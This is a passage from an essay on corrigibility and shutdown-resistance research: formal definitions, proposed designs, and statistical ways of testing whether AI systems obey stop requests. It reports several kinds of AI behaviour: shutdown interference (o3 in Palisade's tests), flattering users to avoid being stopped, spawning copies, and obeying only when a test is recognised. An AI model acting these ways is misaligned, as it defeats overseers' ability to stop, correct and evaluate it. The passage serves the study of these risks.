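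Thorstad also questions whether we need such agents. The theorems describe an agent's preferences before anyone asks it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting on the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep running and still stop on request. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that turn out not to care enough about those wishes, so the two disagree mainly about how likely that is. A defence that works only if training has gone well is of little use as a backup, so I think neutrality is worth studying even if it lowers performance somewhat.

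A different limit is that neutrality only removes the motive to give up reward for influence over shutdown. It doesn't prevent influence that leaves reward unchanged or increases it. The flattering bot earns γ more from flattery whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent in its place flatters its users, and some who should have stopped it don't. The same limit applies to making copies. In a reply under *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST alone doesn't prevent an agent from creating other agents if that helps at every trajectory length. The defender adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would not give up reward to hide what it was doing, so people could probably notice and intervene.

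### Transformed and ranked goals

Hudson's 2025 corrigibility transformation changes an existing goal's reward for accepting a shutdown request. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could reject the request without penalty, and this prediction sets its reward for accepting. If it expects 10 from carrying on, it also gets 10 for stopping, so it gains nothing by resisting. This resembles the compensation in utility indifference and raises the same question about preparation. An agent that plans as though it could reject every request has no incentive to avoid creating a copy that cannot be shut down, so Hudson extends the transformation to any agents the first one creates. He tested the method in two gridworlds, where agents learned the transformed goals and behaved as intended.

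Nayebi's proposal, also from 2025, is closer to constrained optimisation. It gives the agent five scores, ranked in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The scores are weighted so that no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one. A bot that could earn γ by lying to its users would not lie, because truthfulness outranks the task. Nayebi proves that the design is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the agent see different things. Another theorem, which covers many steps and agents that create other agents, bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned each score with a small error.

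Unlike Carey and Everitt's constraints, the five scores do not require the human's full utility function. The protection they provide depends on how well each score measures the property it is named after. For example, flattery that contains no false statements would pass a test of truthfulness but could still keep users from asking the bot to stop.

The wide gaps between weights also magnify errors. Suppose deference has a weight of 1,000 and the task a weight of 1, and each score runs from 0 to 1. An error of 0.01 in the learned score for deference then changes the total by 10, ten times the difference between doing the task perfectly and not doing it at all. The agent would put its effort into whatever raised its faulty deference score.

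## Testing the definitions on trained AI systems

Once an agent exists, an overseer can test it without knowing its objective or how it was trained. Carey calls his thesis conceptual and theoretical and includes no experiments on actual AI systems, so an overseer who wants to use his definitions in a test must first turn them into measurements.

We measure whether a chatbot obeys by randomising the request. In some conversations, a coin toss decides whether the bot receives "stop" or "continue", whatever the user would have said. The share of conversations in which the bot stops, among those where the coin toss chose "stop", estimates P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)), the probability in the definition of obedience.

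Records of ordinary use can't replace tests with random requests. The honest bot described earlier sees its users' values and acts on them. In ordinary use, it would have stopped anyway for everyone who asks it to, so it complies with every request in the records. When the requests are random, half of the "stop" messages come in conversations with users who benefit from it running, and it keeps running for all of them, so its measured obedience falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

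An average can also hide a response. If a bot obeys half of its users and does the opposite of what the others ask, it stops equally often after either request. The definition of response concerns whether a single decision would have been different if the request had changed but the random inputs had not. We can test this in software by saving the system's state, including the seed of its random number generator, and running it twice with different requests. The loan experiment used a similar comparison, changing only the nationality on each application. This method works only if the tester can reset everything the system interacts with, which isn't possible when it interacts with human users.

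We can also test caution by shutting the system down at random moments and comparing its users with people who never had it. The bot that encrypts files would do badly on this test. As with vigilance, we would need some measure of how well off people are.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a bot ignores a stop request with probability p. The chance that it obeys in all n independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For n = 300, this is about 5 per cent when p is 0.01. So if the bot obeys in all 300 trials, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of disobedience is below about 1 per cent. A service that receives 100,000 stop requests a day might still ignore a thousand of them.

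If a system obeys in all n trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. So 3,000 trials without a failure bring the limit to 0.1 per cent, and getting it below one in a million takes about 3 million. No number of trials brings it to zero. Since the definition of obedience requires probability one, a single failure can refute obedience, but no experiment can establish it.

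The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the bot will face. If a bot disobeys only between three and four in the morning, 300 trials at random times would almost certainly reveal it, but 300 trials during office hours would not. Testing 300 rewordings of one scenario has the same weakness.

### What an experiment can say about beliefs

To measure influence on people, we randomise who talks to the system, as the persuasion experiments did. Suppose 60 per cent of people hold some belief after talking to it, compared with 40 per cent of a control group. The average effect is 20 percentage points, but this does not determine how many people hold the belief because of the system.

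There are four kinds of people, depending on what they would believe in each case. The table shows two populations, either of which would produce these results.

| What the person would believe | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the belief only after talking to the system | 20% | 60% |
| Holds it either way | 40% | 0% |
| Holds it only without talking to the system | 0% | 40% |
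| Never holds it | 40% | 0% |

In the first population, the system created the belief in a fifth of people and left everyone else alone. In the second, it changed everybody's mind, in one direction or the other. In general, if a share $p_1$ hold the belief after talking to the system and a share $p_0$ without it, the share c whose belief it created satisfies

$$\max(0,\, p_1 - p_0) \leq c \leq \min(p_1,\, 1 - p_0).$$

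Here that gives a range of 20 to 60 per cent. Of the people who believe it after the conversation, anywhere from a third to all may therefore do so because of the system.

A larger experiment would measure the 60 and the 40 more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow the range. Each person is in only one group, so we never see both of their possible beliefs, which is the same problem we had with the two lawns at the start.

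We can narrow the range by asking people before the experiment whether they lean towards the belief. Suppose half of them do. Among these, 70 per cent hold it without the system and 90 per cent with it. Among the rest, the figures are 10 and 30 per cent. The overall results are still 40 and 60 per cent, but applying the formula to each half separately gives a range of 20 to 30 per cent. Asking this one question may narrow the range more than recruiting thousands of extra participants. We could also assume that the system never stops anyone from holding the belief, which would make the answer exactly 20 per cent, but the experiment can't confirm that assumption.

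Some definitions avoid this difficulty. For example, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blame needs only the difference between the two probabilities, which an experiment can measure. Performative power and the instrumental control incentive still face it because they compare outcomes for the same person.

### Finding the agent by experiment

All of these tests assume that we know which part of a system is the agent. *Discovering Agents* proposes identifying it by changing the consequences of a system's behaviour and checking whether the behaviour adapts. A rock that happens to block a pipe does so as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

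The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left.

Now suppose we usually put the cheese on the left. After enough trials, the mouse learns to go left. If we instead keep the cheese's usual position but make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three quarters of the time, it also learns to go left, so that it slides right. Its rule for choosing adapts to both changes, so the algorithm classifies its choice as a decision.

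The algorithm cuts causal links to find out what the mouse wants. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, so its position matters only as a means. The mouse would still pursue the cheese if getting it had no further effect, so getting the cheese is its utility. If the mouse's choice no longer affected anything, it would stop adapting altogether, which confirms that it adapts for the sake of the consequences.

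This procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can impose any relationship between a variable and its causes. When the assumptions fail, the diagram can be wrong in ways that matter for safety. If a person and a robot share one utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the procedure identifies them as a single agent. The diagram also depends on which variables we include. If we leave out the agent's true utility, the procedure labels the causes of that utility as utilities instead.

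The procedure also exposed a weakness in an earlier safety analysis. *Agent Incentives* had found that a recommender has no incentive to change users' opinions if it is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of their original opinions, because no path in the paper's diagram leads through their later opinions. But if the company built the click model from past data, those data include clicks from users whose opinions had already shifted. If users reacted differently to posts, the data would change, which would change the click model and then the recommender's choices. The recommender would therefore adapt to how its posts affect opinions, although the diagram has no path through later opinions. *Discovering Agents* concludes that graphical criteria are reliable only if the rules for all variables except the decisions are independent of each other.

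*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and his co-authors never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write the same causal model with or without separate mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper also considers the algorithm theoretical rather than practical. That seems fair for large systems, since the basic search for causal links involves fixing all but two variables, in every combination of values. Running the algorithm as a thought experiment takes little effort, though, and can reveal a missing arrow, as it did for the recommender.

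### Testing for intent

Ward and colleagues use the same idea to test for intent. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the agent was acting at least partly to bring that outcome about.

One of the paper's examples is CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right of the level. Other researchers trained an agent on this version, then placed a coin directly in front of it. The agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in varying places, would have been hard to tell apart from the first on the standard levels. But it stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

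Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, which was a leading model at the time.

| What GPT-4 did at first | What they then guaranteed | Did it change its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help | An ambulance was already coming | Yes, it gave advice about aspirin |
| Hinted at bananas, with instructions to make the user say "banana" | The user said "banana" | Yes, it stopped hinting |
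| The same | The user said "apple" | No, it kept hinting |
| Translated French instructions for making an explosive | The user already knew how to make it | Yes, it refused |

The first three results make sense. The last would imply that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user mentioned them, or that it may have understood all along but given more weight to avoiding harm because of the added sentence. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, so it was not a clean intervention.

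They prove that the behavioural test agrees with their original definition of intent if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful, but admit that it is unclear how far language models meet the first one. The evidence also comes only from single conversations, with no rates across repeated trials, and the model could have just been reacting to a different prompt.

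The test could still help distinguish two of our chatbots. Suppose we guarantee that a user will ask the bot to continue, whatever it says. A bot that flatters people only to avoid being stopped would no longer have a reason to flatter them. The bot that earns a small extra reward for flattery would keep flattering, so its effect on the user's request is unintended. But both bots had kept users from stopping them, and only the experiment with random exposure would measure how often.

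### Recovering an agent's causal model

Assessing intent requires a causal model that matches the agent's own. Designers often lack such a model, which is one reason to doubt that causal definitions are practical. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, argue that we can recover one from a sufficiently capable agent.

An agent makes one decision, knowing how its environment has changed. If it does nearly as well as possible after every change in a large set, its choices reveal what it must have learned about cause and effect.

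In a simple thought experiment, an agent earns 1 for guessing correctly whether a patient has a symptom Y, and we want to know the probability θ that a disease X causes it. We tell the agent that we give the patient the disease with probability q and otherwise suppress the symptom. The symptom then appears with probability qθ, so the best guess changes from "no" to "yes" when qθ passes 1/2. If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.625, then θ = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. We can also find out whether the symptom appears without the disease by repeating this with other interventions.

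Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all tasks of this kind, an agent's optimal decisions under all such mixtures of interventions determine the causal graph and probabilities of every variable that affects its utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate. In our example, an agent whose expected score may be up to 0.1 below the best possible could change its guess anywhere between qθ = 0.45 and qθ = 0.55. If it changed at q = 0.625, we could infer only that θ is between 0.72 and 0.88.

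The theorem applies only when the agent's decision does not affect anything that in turn affects its utility, which excludes a recommender that gets clicks by changing opinions. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title claims this. The theorem also assumes that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in its environment, and few real systems have shown any ability like that.

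A recovered model of this kind also predicts only the effects of interventions. Even with a perfect one, we could not tell whether the system had created the belief in 20 or 60 per cent of people.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead study agents that pursue many goals in one environment. A goal may consist of up to n subgoals in order, and the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. To recover its model, we give it either-or goals and see which option it pursues, since this shows which one is more likely to succeed. If an action leads to some state with probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

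$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 with 51 subgoals and about 0.02 with 1,001, so an agent that can carry out long plans must have learned a lot about its environment. But with 51 subgoals and P = 0.001, the bound is about 0.007, seven times the probability itself. An agent may therefore be competent without having learned about rare events, which are often the focus of a safety analysis.

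Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with immediate outcomes need no such model. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities. We therefore cannot count on recovering a model from a system trained with a myopic method like MONA, although the system may have learned one.

Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. For example, if two features of the world always change together within a single time step, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until somebody intervenes on one of them.

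Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was low and fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. The theorem covers only environments that the agent observes fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove this restriction. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. We are still far from recovering a chatbot's model of its users this way, since modelling a person would take far more than 20 states.

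### Giving agents a causal diagram

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model draw a causal influence diagram of its task, with decisions, outside factors and utilities such as "privacy violation". The agent receives the diagram as text, uses it to consider the consequences of its next action, and may update it after each step.

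On RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 4,050 cases of harmful code, this led to more refusals than a plain prompt or a prompt that stressed safety.

| Model | Refusals, plain prompt | Refusals, safety prompt | Refusals, diagram | Harmful code succeeds, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% | 37% |
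| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% | 52% |

Updating the diagram made little difference here, because the danger was already in the initial request. Updating mattered more on a benchmark of phone tasks, where GPT-4o refused 80 per cent of risky tasks with updates and 37 per cent without. In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the messages turn out to be about planning a theft.

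The diagrams roughly tripled the cost of each action. With them, GPT-4o and Claude completed up to 14 per cent fewer harmless phone tasks, mostly because they asked for permission before reading messages.

These results don't test the definitions of influence and response, because nobody computed an incentive from the diagrams. Also, a model that refuses a harmful request is disobeying its user, even if it is right to refuse. A smaller test is closer to control. In ten phone tasks, the agent came across instructions that a stranger had planted in a message or post. GPT-4o resisted one of these attacks with a safety prompt and seven with the diagram. Claude went from seven to ten and Gemini from none to one, while Qwen stayed at three. Hahm and colleagues found that Gemini and Qwen sometimes added the stranger's instructions to their own diagrams. The models date from 2024, and it isn't clear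 how much of the improvement came from the causal structure rather than the extra reasoning.

### Compliance and release decisions

The clearest evidence on obedience comes from tests in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down. Palisade Research (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, reported that OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions included only a warning that a shutdown might come, and in 7 of 100 when they also included an order to allow it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 70 to 87 per cent and 3 to 14 per cent, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

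So far H has stood for a single request, but these figures show that the wording of a request can matter a great deal. A tester therefore has to randomise over the wordings people will actually use. If half of those wordings gave only a warning, a model with these rates would interfere 43 per cent of the time. Even with the clearest instruction, the model failed seven times, so it was not obedient by Carey and Everitt's definition.

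An instruction can also set a standing limit. For example, a company might let an agent attack some of the company's computers to test their security but put the rest out of scope. We could test the response to such a limit as we would for a stop request, by putting a particular computer in scope in a randomly chosen half of the runs and out of scope in the other half. An agent that attacked the computer equally often in both halves would be ignoring the limit. If the agent attacked less often when the computer was out of scope, the difference would measure how far the agent responded to the limit.

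Test results could inform decisions about releasing a model. If a model repeatedly exceeded a limit in testing, its developer would have enough reason to hold it back, even without proving that any probability is exactly one or zero. It is much harder to say how many trials within the limit would justify a release.

### Agents that recognise a test

All of these measurements assume that a system behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Suppose a chatbot earns reward for conversation time, but its overseers retrain it if they catch it ignoring a stop request in a test. If it can recognise tests, its best policy is to obey stop requests during tests and ignore them the rest of the time. The chatbot therefore has a response incentive on whether the conversation is a test.

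The trials are much weaker evidence if the bot can recognise them as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always obeys in those, only about 30 of 300 trials are informative. Even with no failures, its rate of disobedience in ordinary use could still be about 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if all 300 were informative. If it recognises every test, we learn nothing from the trials about its behaviour in ordinary use.

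We can check whether a system responds to being tested by giving it the same request with and without signs of a test. A difference in behaviour would show that it does. If there is no difference, the system may still respond to signs that we did not think to vary. Looking inside the system for a representation of being tested might help, although a behavioural definition was meant to make that unnecessary.

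Another approach is to test chatbots during ordinary use. A company could pick one real conversation in 10,000 at random and send the bot a stop request that the user did not make. A service with 3 million conversations a day would get 300 trials daily. The bot might still learn that requests that don't fit the conversation are tests, so the company would have to make them resemble what users write. The tests would interrupt a few conversations, and the company could ask for users' consent in advance. This approach would not work for a system that runs an electricity network, because nobody could shut it down at random just to see whether it complies.
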